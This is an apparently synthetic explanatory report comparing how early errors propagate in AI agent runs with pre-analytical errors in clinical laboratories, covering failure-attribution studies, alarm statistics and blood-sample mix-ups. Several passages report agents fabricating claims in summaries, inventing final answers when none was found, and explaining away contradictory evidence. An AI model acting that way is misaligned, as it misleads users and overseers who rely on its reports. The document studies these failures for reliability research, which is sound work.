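# Detecting early errors in multi-step AI agent runs from later evidence

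## Agent trajectories, laboratory tests and the terms for their errors

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and choosing its next action. A run can last dozens or hundreds of steps. People mostly judge it by its outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests or the report reads well. An early mistake can go uncorrected and leave nothing odd in the final output. Finding it then means working backwards from the record of later steps.

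Clinical laboratories have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Several people handle a blood sample before a machine measures it. Most laboratory errors happen during that handling, and the result often still looks normal. This report compares agent runs with laboratory tests because laboratories have counted how often their checks catch such errors and how often they raise false alarms.

### A run of 25 steps

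A trajectory, or run, is the ordered record of one attempt at a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides every step of a run into a thought (the model's reasoning, in text), an action (such as a command, a search or an edit) and an observation (whatever the environment returned). The software-repair and terminal runs in the paper's collection averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

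*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also includes the state in a trajectory, which it writes as x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁ and so on, where a is an action, o its observed result, and x the state of the agent and its surroundings at that moment. The state includes the agent's notes and plans as well as the files it works with. Mistakes spread through the state because a later step often uses what an earlier step stored instead of going back to the source.

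In an invented example, a town council asks an agent how much the town spent on road repair per resident in 2024. At step 3, the agent uses a spreadsheet tool to read the column headed 2024 in the town's accounts and saves the answer, €4.16 million, in its notes. Whoever prepared the file misplaced the headings by one column, so the figure is actually for 2023. At step 8, the agent divides by the number of households instead of residents. It notices this at step 10 and divides again, by 52,000 residents, which gives €80 each. At step 14, it opens the council's minutes and finds road spending for 2024 of €5.2 million. It reasons that this figure probably includes bridges, though the minutes don't mention them, and keeps its own number. It spends the next ten steps on charts and wording, and at step 25 it delivers a tidy report that gives the answer as €80 instead of the correct €100.

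### Fault, error and failure

The standard terms for what happened come from dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the example, the slipped headings are the fault. They lay dormant in the file until step 3, when they produced an error, the €4.16 million in the agent's notes. The failure came at step 25, when the agent delivered the report.

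An error is latent until a message or signal indicates it. The wrong figure stayed latent for 22 steps, even though the minutes contradicted it at step 14, because the contradiction raised no alarm. Meanwhile the error propagated, as the wrong total produced a wrong amount per resident, which went into a chart and then into a paragraph. Many errors, such as the division by households, never get that far. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the system may never need the wrong part of its state, or may overwrite it in time.

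What counts as a failure depends on the task's specification, which Wang and colleagues divide into the required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take and the budget. An agent that makes a correct refund but skips the required identity check achieves the outcome but breaks a rule. A checker that sees only the final balance cannot detect this outcome-preserving fault, because the fault does not change the balance.

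Agent researchers use these words more loosely. For example, in *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) call the problematic step itself an error, whereas the older definition places the error in the state that the step leaves behind. The loose usage is convenient and mostly harmless, but it causes trouble when someone wants to repair a run, because redoing the wrong step does not correct everything that later steps copied from it.

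### Four candidates for "where it went wrong"

Asked to point to the place where the road-repair run went wrong, four careful people could name four different steps.

The *origin* is the earliest point at which the run's state became wrong in a way that led to the failure, which here is step 3.

The *first mistake* is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. In this run it is step 8, because the council's question, which the agent could see, used the word "residents". Step 3 does not count, because the agent asked for the column headed 2024 and got it. Rahman and colleagues, whose annotators label runs this way, explicitly rule out hindsight. They also allow that a later step may offset a mistake, as happened here.

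The *decisive step* is the one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. Z(τ) is 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the trajectory that results from replacing the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keeping the earlier steps, and letting the later ones adjust. The mistake at t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and if several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts. In the case of the council's report, step 14 is decisive because correcting it, by taking the minutes seriously, would have produced €100, while correcting step 8 would have changed nothing in the report.

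The *symptom* is the later point at which the error becomes visible in an output or in how the run ends. Here it is step 25, where only someone who knows the right answer can see the error. Writing up the stored figures was correct at that step, so this is a silent failure, meaning a failed run whose last step looks correct on its own.

The choice of step 14 is debatable. A correct figure at step 3 would also have saved the run, so an annotator who counts step 3 as a mistake in hindsight would have to call it decisive. The formula can't settle whether step 3 was a mistake, because it applies only to steps that someone has already judged to be mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three experts read the logs and reasoned about what would have happened, without replaying the runs with corrected steps. They marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain.

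Two or more of the four terms often refer to the same step. If the headings had been in order and the agent had looked at the wrong column, step 3 would have been the origin, the first mistake and the decisive step. Wang and colleagues compared their origin labels with the decisive steps that Zhang's group had labelled in 88 failed runs. The two coincided in 40 runs. In 37 the origin came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the decisive step. In the other 11 the origin came later. A language model located these origins by following a written protocol, and no human annotators repeated the work, so the counts are approximate. The mismatches are still common enough to matter to anyone who trains or grades a checker on one kind of label and then uses it to look for another.

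A case from Zhao and colleagues shows the same spread in a real run. An agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to change into the repository's directory failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory. The researchers call this point lock-in because they saw no recovery after it. The agent wrote every page of the site there and got no error message until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not a repository. The council's agent never got an error message.

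### The three phases of a laboratory test

A blood test is also a chain of steps. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* (Mrazek, Lippi and colleagues, 2020) describes these steps, from the choice of a test, through collection, identification, transport, preparation and analysis, to the report, its interpretation and the medical action. People in the field call this the brain-to-brain loop because it starts and ends in a clinician's brain.

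Laboratories divide the testing loop into three phases. The pre-analytical phase, before measurement, runs from the clinician's request to the start of the sample's examination, according to the international standard ISO 15189 as quoted in *The impact of laboratory staff training workshops on coagulation specimen rejection rates*. The analytical phase is the measurement itself, and the post-analytical phase covers what people and computers do with the result. *Preanalytical Errors in Clinical Laboratory Testing at a Glance* (Nordin, Ab Rahim and colleagues, 2024) lists typical errors for each phase. Before measurement, someone may misidentify the patient, pick the wrong tube or draw blood from an arm with an infusion running into it. During measurement, equipment may malfunction or samples may get mixed up. Afterwards, a result may go missing, or someone may copy or interpret it wrongly.

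The analytical phase has the most systematic protection. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) describes the daily routine, in which staff run control samples with known target values, usually bought from a supplier. They plot the results on a chart marked in standard deviations and apply fixed rules for when to stop the analyser. If the analyser reads too high, or its results scatter too widely, the control results go off target along with the patients' results.

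Suppose a nurse puts Mr Jansen's label on Mrs Okafor's blood. The analyser measures the blood accurately, and the control material also gives the correct result, because it comes from a bottle and isn't collected or labelled on the ward. The control can reveal only faults that occur between when it enters the process and when the result comes out. Even then, it can miss a brief fault that affects one sample, such as a clot in the pipette, because the clot may be gone by the next control run.

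Laboratories call a sample whose blood is not from the patient on the label *wrong blood in tube*. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) put the rate at about 1 sample in 1,000, which they consider an underestimate. AHRQ PSNet's *right patient wrong sample*, on a US government patient-safety site, reports that laboratories catch 85 per cent of mislabelled specimens before they release a result, mostly when the specimen and its request form arrive. However, that figure can include only the mislabelled specimens that someone eventually found, and checking the paperwork cannot catch the error when the label and form match but the blood is someone else's. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, lists sample mix-ups among the errors that can get past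 earlier quality control and show up in a delta check, which compares a result with the same patient's previous one.

The accounts file in the example has the same weakness. An integrity check at step 3 would have passed it, since every number in it was intact. Wang and colleagues point out that an item an agent has stored can be undamaged and still wrong, because its correctness depends on where it came from and what it means.

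### How good is an alarm?

In both fields, a check's *sensitivity* is the share of cases with an error that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct cases that it flags. For control rules, laboratory staff call these the probability of error detection and the probability of false rejection. Gruber and colleagues give false-alarm rates for a rule that stops the machine whenever any control result lies more than two standard deviations from its mean. The rate is 4.6 per cent with one control sample, 8.9 per cent with two and 13.0 per cent with three. A laboratory that applies the rule to 20 kinds of test, with two controls each, should expect nearly two false alarms per round.

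The person who receives an alarm wants a different number, the *positive predictive value* (PPV), which is the share of alarms that point to a real error. With sensitivity s, false-alarm rate f and a share p of cases that contain an error:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The numerator is the true alarms and the denominator is all alarms. The result depends heavily on p, a property of the cases rather than the check. The table shows results for one invented check, with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, applied to 10,000 cases at a time.

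| Share of cases with an error | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7.4% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 66% | 5,280 | 170 | 97% |

The top row uses the estimated rate of wrong blood in tube. The 50 per cent row matches the data on which Sürmeli and colleagues trained their detectors, where they swapped samples between patients until about half the pairs were wrong. A score on such data is a poor guide to performance in a working hospital, so they also report PPV at an assumed error rate of 0.5 per cent. Failures are much more common in agent benchmarks. In the collection that Zhao and colleagues annotated, 1,184 of 1,794 runs (66 per cent) failed, so even a mediocre detector would have a high PPV. The runs that Zhang and colleagues collected all failed, so there were no correct runs on which a detector could raise a false alarm.

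The rate of false alarms also depends on whether they are counted per step or per run. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct steps will raise at least one false alarm in 22 per cent of runs with 25 correct steps, if its errors are independent.

### How far the comparison goes

Early errors are hard to find in agent runs and laboratory tests for the same reasons. Each step relies on the output of earlier steps and seldom rechecks it. Checks tend to come late, at the analyser or the final answer, while many errors enter earlier. A wrong output is also usually plausible. For example, €80 per resident is a believable amount, and Mrs Okafor's potassium result would be believable for Mr Jansen.

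Laboratory tests differ from agent runs mainly in repeating the same process. Control material works because the analyser processes it exactly as it processes the next patient's blood. An agent's model generates new steps for each task, and Wang and colleagues note that even a retry of the same request may differ in content and form. A good result on a known task is therefore weak evidence about step 3 of a new task. The contrast is less sharp for the pre-analytical phase, the part of laboratory work most like an agent run. Westgard observes in *Quality Control "Outside the box"* that measurement is essentially the same everywhere, while a specimen's route to the instrument differs from site to site.

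Laboratories also have population data. Sürmeli and colleagues started with 799,721 samples from 154,998 patients at one hospital and used repeated blood counts to learn how much one person's values normally change. Benchmarks give agent researchers similar data on a small scale, since many systems attempt the same tasks. But an agent working on a council's accounts will often have no earlier run to compare with.

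An agent can go back and repair its work, whereas blood collected in the wrong tube can't be corrected. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71 per cent of successful runs the agent had overcome at least one error. This complicates the counting of false alarms. An alarm at step 8 of the council's run would have correctly flagged that step but would not have helped with the failure. If the agent had read the correct year at step 3, the run would have succeeded, and the same alarm would have been false if judged by run but not if judged by step.

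## Where errors enter

### What laboratories have counted

The best-known figures on where laboratory errors happen come from one emergency laboratory at the university hospital in Padua, Italy. In *Mistakes in a stat laboratory*, Plebani and Carraro (1997) monitored four hospital departments for three months and counted any defect between ordering a test and reporting its result. They found 189 mistakes in 40,490 analyses, or 0.47 per cent. Of these mistakes, 68.2 per cent happened before the sample was analysed, 13.3 per cent during the analysis and 18.5 per cent after it.

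Ten years later Carraro and Plebani (2007), in *Errors in a Stat Laboratory*, repeated the study with the same design. Doctors and nurses checked all results carefully and reported any they doubted, and a laboratory physician visited the wards every day to investigate. Among 51,746 analyses, they questioned 393 findings, and 160 of these (41 per cent) turned out to be errors. This time 61.9 per cent of the errors were pre-analytical, 15 per cent analytical and 23.1 per cent post-analytical.

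Post-analytical errors fell from about 860 to 710 per million analyses, but their share of all errors rose, only because pre-analytical errors fell faster, from about 3,200 to 1,900 per million. That faster fall was partly because far fewer samples contained infusion fluid, a problem that Mrazek and colleagues report went from 20.6 to 1.9 per cent (presumably of all errors) after corrective action. They also put the pre-analytical share of laboratory errors in general at 61.9 to 68.2 per cent, but both ends of that range come from Padua.

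*The Nature, Causes, and Clinical Impact of Errors in the Clinical Laboratory* (van Moll, Egberts and colleagues, 2023) analysed incident reports that staff at the university hospital in Utrecht had filed voluntarily. The first 600 reports on diagnostic testing from 2017 and 2018 included 327 about the laboratory process. The error occurred before the analysis in 252 of these (77.1 per cent), during it in 44 (13.5 per cent) and after it in 26 (8.0 per cent). The researchers could not assign the other five to a stage.

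Going by the study's list of error types, about 114 of these 252 errors were things that went missing or came late, such as lost specimens (26), processing delays (21) and samples that nobody collected (20). These errors were bound to be noticed, because a doctor who is waiting for a result will eventually ask where it is. Only ten of the reports concerned an incorrect patient identity, an error that can produce a normal-looking number for the wrong person.

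This may be why the reported pre-analytical errors caused major or disastrous harm in only 4 per cent of cases, against 18 per cent for analytical errors and 27 per cent for post-analytical ones, though the last two figures rest on only eight and seven cases. Van Moll and colleagues explain that pre-analytical errors often stop or delay a test, while the later kinds take longer to detect. In one analytical case, a baby's lipase (a pancreatic enzyme) was reported as 858, up from 51 the day before. Doctors began treatment for suspected pancreatitis, but when the laboratory retested the sample, the value was 28.

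### Why the pre-analytical share runs from a third to 98 per cent

Westgard's *Errors before the Laboratory* (2007) cites a literature review in which the share of laboratory errors that were pre-analytical, meaning they arose before the sample was analysed, ranged from 31 to 75 per cent. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors*, found a share of 98.4 per cent. They combined technologists' interventions, incident reports and automated reports from the laboratory's computer system, and found 87,317 errors among 37.7 million results. Haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells in the sample, made up 69.6 per cent of all errors. Excluding haemolysis, the pre-analytical share was 94.6 per cent.

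When these shares are converted into rates, the two studies roughly agree on pre-analytical errors. Lin and colleagues found about 2,300 per million results, compared with 1,900 in Padua in 2006. But they found only 12 analytical errors per million, compared with about 460 in Padua. Analysers have improved since 2006, but a fortyfold difference is probably also partly due to how the two studies looked for errors.

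Part of the variation comes from what researchers count as an error. *Clinical chemistry laboratory errors at St. Paul's Hospital Millennium Medical College* (Tadesse, Desta and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,633 test requests in Addis Ababa and counted 541 errors, 72.3 per cent of them pre-analytical. It separately listed 1,185 forms that lacked clinical information. Counting those forms as pre-analytical errors would raise the pre-analytical share to 91 per cent.

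Who reports the errors also matters. Westgard asks how different studies would treat a test order that does not match its tube. If the laboratory spots the mismatch and stops the test, clinicians on the ward never see a suspicious result, so the Padua method may miss the error. That method also leaves out quality control failures caught before any result goes out. A Texas study discussed by Westgard used the laboratory's own quality records instead and found no analytical errors in six months. Westgard doubts that any laboratory could go that long without a test drifting out of control.

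Analytical errors made up 15 per cent of the 160 errors in the 2006 Padua study, or 24. According to Westgard, 46 of the 160 errors led to inappropriate care, and 24 of those 46 were analytical. Every analytical error in the count had therefore affected a patient's care. Perhaps the clinicians noticed analytical errors mainly when they had consequences, and overlooked others.

Direct observation can find errors that don't appear in routine records. For *Preanalytical Phase Errors* (2020), Sonmez, Yıldız and colleagues watched 73 nurses in Ankara draw blood into 1,347 tubes over one week. They reported the wrong fill volume in 201 tubes, or 14.9 per cent. The laboratory's records for the same week showed 5 such errors in 3,376 tubes, or 0.15 per cent. The paper's detailed counts add up to 201 only if biochemistry tubes count as errors when less than half full. With a threshold of three-quarters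 full, the total would be 443 tubes, about a third of those observed.

The nurses followed the patient identification guideline in only 22 per cent of blood draws, yet the study recorded no misidentified samples that week. For outpatients, a secretary had already checked the patient's identity before handing over the labelled tubes. The skipped checks were faults that did not change the outcome, so a count of wrong samples does not include them.

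Each published share therefore mixes how often errors happen with how often someone notices them. If phase i contains Nᵢ errors and a study detects a fraction dᵢ of them, the share it reports is

Nᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ Nⱼdⱼ

For fill volume in Ankara, d was about 1 in 100. Bonini, Plebani and colleagues (2002), in *Errors in laboratory medicine*, also found that error counts across the literature depend on the detection method. Careful analysis of the process found substantially more errors than complaints or reports of near accidents did. Most counts still put the pre-analytical phase first, so that ranking is probably right, but the exact percentages depend as much on the method as on the laboratory.

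### When coding agents go wrong

Zhao and colleagues collected runs from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each used with three agent programs. The 89 tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems scored only on the final state. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the researchers marked the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure. They also marked the point of lock-in, after which they saw no recovery, and the first observable sign of trouble, if there was one.

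The median failed run had 27 steps. The determining error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16. Within individual runs, the agent had a median of only one step to recover between the error and lock-in, even though the two medians are about five steps apart. There was no gap in 39 per cent of runs, and in 20 per cent it was longer than ten steps. The median for the first sign covers only runs that had one, so it excludes failures that stayed hidden to the end.

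Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run and settled the final version. Their agreement on the three moments had a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But some of that agreement may come from both reviewers leaving the same drafted label in place.

### Which errors reach a research report

Deep-research agents search the web over many rounds and write up what they find. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke the runs of six such systems into single claims and planned actions, then used an automated pipeline to check each one against the documents the agent had retrieved. They deliberately chose 100 questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, so the error rates are higher than ordinary users should expect.

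Depending on the system, 22 to 32 per cent of claims either had no support in the retrieved material or cited the wrong document. Planning went wrong less often, with 0.4 to 4 per cent of planned actions departing from what the user wanted. However, agents also did not address 4 to 28 per cent of the user's restrictions, for instance by disregarding "full-time" in a job search.

The researchers used a language model to identify the earliest error that led to each failure on the 50 questions with short, checkable answers. For most systems, this was often a fabricated claim in an intermediate summary. Some failures had no detectable error until the end, when the commercial systems often invented an answer, while Salesforce's open-source agent reported that it had not found an answer.

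Only 0.2 to 1.8 per cent of planned actions built on earlier hallucinated content, far below the share of claims that were faulty. This suggests that agents abandon many early errors, but the evidence is weak because a false claim can go straight into the report without influencing any search.

Zhan and colleagues also traced later hallucinations back to the earlier ones they seemed to depend on. They could do this for only three systems because the others showed too little of their intermediate work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the source errors fell in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent had fewer early sources, and more than 40 per cent of its errors came in the last third. Replacing its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 on 20 questions hardly changed the share of propagated errors that came late (43.4 against 42.7 per cent), so the timing may depend more on how the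 agent organises its work than on the model.

### Are the errors really early?

The 57 per cent figure is close to what chance would produce. If errors occur evenly throughout a run and any two are equally likely to be linked, the earlier error in a linked pair will fall in the first third of the run 56 per cent of the time, because the chance that both fall later is (2/3)², or 44 per cent. This model is crude, but it shows that errors that lead to later ones will tend to be early even if errors in general are not.

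Annotation rules can have a similar effect. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators marked all the failures in a run and then chose the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. Zhang's group also took the earliest step when several qualified as decisive. If a run has k candidate mistakes at random positions, the chance that all of them come after a fraction x of the run is (1 − x)ᵏ. Setting this to one half gives the median position of the earliest:

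x = 1 − (1/2)^(1/k)

With two candidate errors, the median position of the first is 29 per cent of the way through the run, and with three it is 21 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' medians, step 7 of 27, give 26 per cent. The model doesn't fully apply to their work because they did not require annotators to choose the first error. But annotators who know that a run failed and are trying to find where a chain of errors began have good reason to keep checking earlier steps.

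Errors also look earlier when a run continues long after lock-in. Of the failed runs, 82 per cent continued past that point, and agents that spent the remaining time repairing the wrong problem took a median of 21 more steps. If those agents had given up sooner, the same error at step 7 would have occurred a larger fraction of the way through the run.

There are still good reasons to expect early errors to matter. An agent decides at the start what the task requires and what its working environment is like, and it seldom revisits those decisions. Zhan and colleagues found that agents made much more use of documents from early searches than from late ones, even when the later documents were more relevant. In half of the runs with a visible sign of error, the first sign appeared by about step 16, so the error must have entered before then. This limit depends less on which error the annotators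 chose. The evidence therefore suggests that errors come well before their symptoms, but it does not establish that they cluster in the first quarter of a run.

"Early" has a slightly different meaning in a laboratory, where a pre-analytical error is early because samples are always collected before they are measured. An agent collects new material throughout its run, so it can open the wrong file at step 20 as easily as at step 3.

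### Kinds of early error

Some of the errors that agents make have a close laboratory counterpart, and others have none.

| Error | Frequency in agent runs | Laboratory counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or partly ignored task | 14.9% of determining errors (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong test ordered, 8.9% of reports (van Moll and colleagues) |
| Flawed plan | 0.4–4% of planned actions (Zhan and colleagues) | None |
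| Unchecked assumption | 30.7% of determining errors (Zhao and colleagues) | Skipped identity check |
| Invented fact | 10–15% of claims (Zhan and colleagues) | None |
| Misread observation | 4.4% of determining errors (Zhao and colleagues) | Wrong result reported, 3.1% of reports (van Moll and colleagues) |

An agent can carry out a task perfectly and still produce a useless result if the user gave it the wrong task. The 14.9 per cent in the table refers to a slightly different error, in which the instructions were right but the agent ignored or forgot part of them. Such errors are almost impossible to see without the instructions. Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to read the beginnings of runs and say which were already beyond recovery. It caught 3 per cent of the cases due to ignored requirements when it knew only the task's name, and 22 per cent when it was given the requirements.

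An agent's flawed plan has no real counterpart in laboratory work, because staff follow a written procedure and don't devise a new one for each sample. Invented facts have no counterpart either, because an analyser needs a sample to produce a number, whereas a language model can write one without any source. None of the 36 error types in the Utrecht study covers invented facts.

The comparison with human error fits unchecked assumptions much better. A nurse who skips the identity check usually has the right patient, and an agent that assumes a command worked is usually right too. The habit persists because it rarely causes trouble. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent tried to create a shared folder with sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got an error saying that sudo could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually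 created the folder in the wrong place. But its second command called sudo only if creating the folder succeeded, so when the same error appeared again, the folder already existed.

Zhao and colleagues class this as a false premise, although someone else could reasonably call it a misread output. The division between the 30.7 and 4.4 per cent in the table therefore depends partly on judgement. Misreading can also happen earlier in an agent run than in laboratory testing. People usually read a laboratory result at the end of the process, so misreading it is a post-analytical error, whereas an agent reads something at almost every step and can misread it as early as step 2.

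The council's misaligned accounts are an example of another kind of error, faulty source material. The closest laboratory counterpart is a damaged or contaminated sample, which the analyser may measure correctly. The research-agent study largely leaves out this kind of error, because it counts a claim as supported if a retrieved document supports it, even when the document is wrong. Laboratory staff can detect haemolysis because it turns the serum red, and they can compare each tube with a colour chart, but the accounts had no comparable visible sign of a fault.

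## How an early error survives to a plausible result

### What it takes for a fault to show

The misplaced headings in the council's accounts did no harm until someone used the file. Software testers know this situation well, because a faulty program can pass a great many tests. Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give three conditions that must occur in sequence before a fault causes a failure:

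1. *Execution*: an input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. *Infection*: the faulty code makes the program's data wrong.
3. *Propagation*: the wrong data reach an output.

The sequence can stop at any point. If the council had asked about something recorded in another file, the agent would never have read the misplaced column. If the town had spent the same amount on roads in 2023 and 2024, the wrong column would have contained the right number. The division by households did make the agent's notes wrong, but the error never reached the report. Voas and Miller call such an error cancelled. It does no damage, but it also gives the tester no sign that a fault exists.

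*PIE* (Voas, 1992) proposed estimating the probability of each condition separately. To estimate execution, a tester runs the program on random inputs and counts how often it reaches a given line. For infection, the tester alters the line slightly and counts how often the resulting data differ. For propagation, the tester pauses the program just after the line, overwrites a variable with a random value, and counts how often the final output changes. Suppose every input reaches the line, the altered line changes the data in 345 of 1,000 executions, and the overwritten variable changes the output in 3 of 10. If those estimates hold for a real fault, only about 10 per cent of tests (0.345 × 0.3) will produce a wrong output, and the rest will pass.

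An error is least likely to propagate through a step that condenses many possible inputs into few possible outputs. A program that reports only whether a number is odd or even will be right about half the time even if it has the wrong number. An agent's final answer condenses a run in much the same way. In the council's run, 25 steps of files, notes and sums became one amount in euros. Voas and Miller advise programmers to let each part of a program return more of its internal data than good style normally allows, because the extra data may expose a fault. The council would have been more likely to spot the error if the report had quoted the total and the column it came from.

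Even an error that spreads may go unnoticed if nobody looks in the right place. *Ripples of a Mutation* tracked more than 43,000 small, deliberately inserted faults through 1.1 million test runs. Once a fault had made the program's data wrong, the error usually spread, but it did not always make a test fail. The tests could have caught a significant portion of the faults they missed by checking the program's intermediate data. In practice, then, a fourth condition for detecting an error is that someone inspects the wrong output and can recognise it as wrong. This condition was not met for the council's report, because its readers saw €80 and had nothing to compare it with.

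### Blood from the wrong patient

Wrong blood in tube also tends to go unnoticed when the sample is inspected, because only a comparison with something already known about the named patient can reveal the swap. Blood banks compare the blood group they have just measured with the one on file. Grimm, Friedberg and colleagues (2010), in *Mislabeled Samples and Wrong Blood in Tube*, collected 30 days of these comparisons from 122 laboratories, nearly all in the United States. The measured and recorded blood groups differed in 0.04 per cent of cases, or about 1 in 2,500.

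The true rate must be higher. A patient with no earlier blood group on file offers nothing to compare, and two patients may happen to have the same group. The size of the second effect is easy to estimate. If groups O, A, B and AB make up 45, 40, 11 and 4 per cent of a population, the chance that two random people share a group is

0.45² + 0.40² + 0.11² + 0.04² ≈ 0.38

so the comparison can reveal only about 62 per cent of swaps. An international study from 2001, which Grimm and colleagues cite, found a median rate of 1 in 3,178 samples before correcting for shared groups and 1 in 1,986 afterwards, which is almost exactly this ratio. The same correction would raise the American rate to roughly 1 in 1,600.

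Sürmeli and colleagues estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 for blood samples in general. About half of the hospitals in the American study gave transfusion patients a special armband, so ordinary blood tests may well have a higher rate.

When a new sample's blood group disagreed with the one on file, the earlier group was correct in only 56.5 per cent of cases in the 30-day count, and in a third of cases in the laboratories' figures for a full year. Many of the other earlier results were presumably mix-ups that looked like any other result on file until a new sample contradicted them.

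*Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026) describes 992 cases of wrong blood in tube, all near misses, that British hospitals reported to the national transfusion-safety scheme for 2025, the most in any year. Staff found 115 before testing and 804 during testing or when authorising the result. Another 49 were found only after testing was complete, often because a clinician looked through the patient's results. Laboratories had missed these because the two patients had the same blood group or the wrong sample was the first one on record.

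Both patients' blood groups were known in 719 of the cases. In 336 of those, the mix-up could have led to a transfusion of incompatible red cells. In the other 383, the patient would have received compatible blood by luck, and the error might have had no further effect.

One of the British cases closely resembles step 14 of the council's run, where the agent explained away a contradictory figure. A midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another patient with the same first name, surname and year of birth. When the midwife checked the details with the woman, the date of birth did not match. The midwife assumed someone had made a clerical error at registration, and changed the details and earlier records. This removed the discrepancy that could have alerted the next person. The laboratory discovered the error because the woman's blood group differed from the one on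 file, but there was a fair chance that the two would have matched.

### A diluted blood count

If someone draws blood from an intravenous line, or from a vein just downstream of one, infusion fluid may get into the tube. The analyser correctly measures the diluted sample. If a fraction m of the sample is fluid, each count and concentration falls to (1 − m) times its true value. With 13 per cent fluid, a haemoglobin of 8.0 grams per decilitre is measured as 6.96, which is believable for a sick patient and just below 7, the most common threshold for a red-cell transfusion.

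Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, searched for samples diluted by IV fluid in a year of results from medical centres at the University of Utah and Washington University in St. Louis. They examined sets of three consecutive blood counts from the same patient, with the first and last each within 48 hours of the middle one. Haemoglobin, platelets and white cells drop together in a diluted sample and recover in the next. The researchers trained a model for each centre on real results, half of which they had diluted artificially.

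The models flagged 2,208 middle counts in Utah (2.0 per cent) and 7,559 in St. Louis (2.3 per cent). The laboratories had reported all of them as ordinary results, without comment. The researchers had set the models to avoid false alarms. On 1,000 expert-reviewed sets from each centre, about 80 per cent of the flags were correct, but the models caught only 40 per cent of the diluted samples in Utah and 35 per cent in St. Louis. The real share of diluted samples is therefore probably higher than 2 per cent, and experts in an earlier review estimated it at about 4 per cent. These figures cover only patients who had several counts in quick succession, mostly inpatients.

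A further test used 4,143 chemistry samples drawn from the same patients within five minutes of a clearly diluted blood count. Of these, 82 per cent also showed signs of infusion fluid, which makes it unlikely that the models were mainly picking up random variation.

They then looked for transfusions that followed a diluted count, and called one potentially unnecessary if haemoglobin afterwards was above 8 and higher than in both earlier samples. In Utah, 686 transfusions met this definition, which is 9 per cent of those with a usable set of three counts and about 5 per cent of all recorded transfusions. In St. Louis, 1,690 did, or 6 per cent and about 4 per cent.

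These numbers are less certain than the 2 per cent. A transfusion raises haemoglobin, so a real drop followed by treatment can resemble a diluted sample. Among counts taken before a transfusion, only about 54 per cent of the models' flags were correct. Expert reviewers agreed with the classification of 96 per cent of the transfusions labelled potentially unnecessary, but the researchers had developed the rule on the same cases. Even if the true number is half the estimate, that is still more than a thousand transfusions in one year at two centres.

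The transfusion also makes the error harder to notice. A doctor who sees haemoglobin rise from 6.96 to 9 after giving blood will naturally conclude that the treatment worked. Similarly, an agent can act on a false belief and then take the resulting change in its environment as confirmation.

### How agents' mistakes lead to more mistakes

In the largest study of how errors persist in agent runs, Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs, most of them with models from 2025. There were 1,851 terminal tasks, which the paper calls computer use, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. Rahman and colleagues took the labels for all the other steps from existing datasets of software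 and terminal runs, which they checked and standardised.

To count as a mistake, a decision had to be wrong on the evidence available at the time, change something, and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last requirement would make recovery impossible. The annotators evidently read it less strictly, since they marked mistakes in 343 runs that ended in success.

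Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted 6,967 mistakes into families and labeled each as fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. The last column of this table shows the published counts multiplied by the shares of mistakes labeled fresh.

| Family of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Fresh, within the family | Approximate number of fresh mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
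| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Judging its own progress | 4.3% | 19% | 60 |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |

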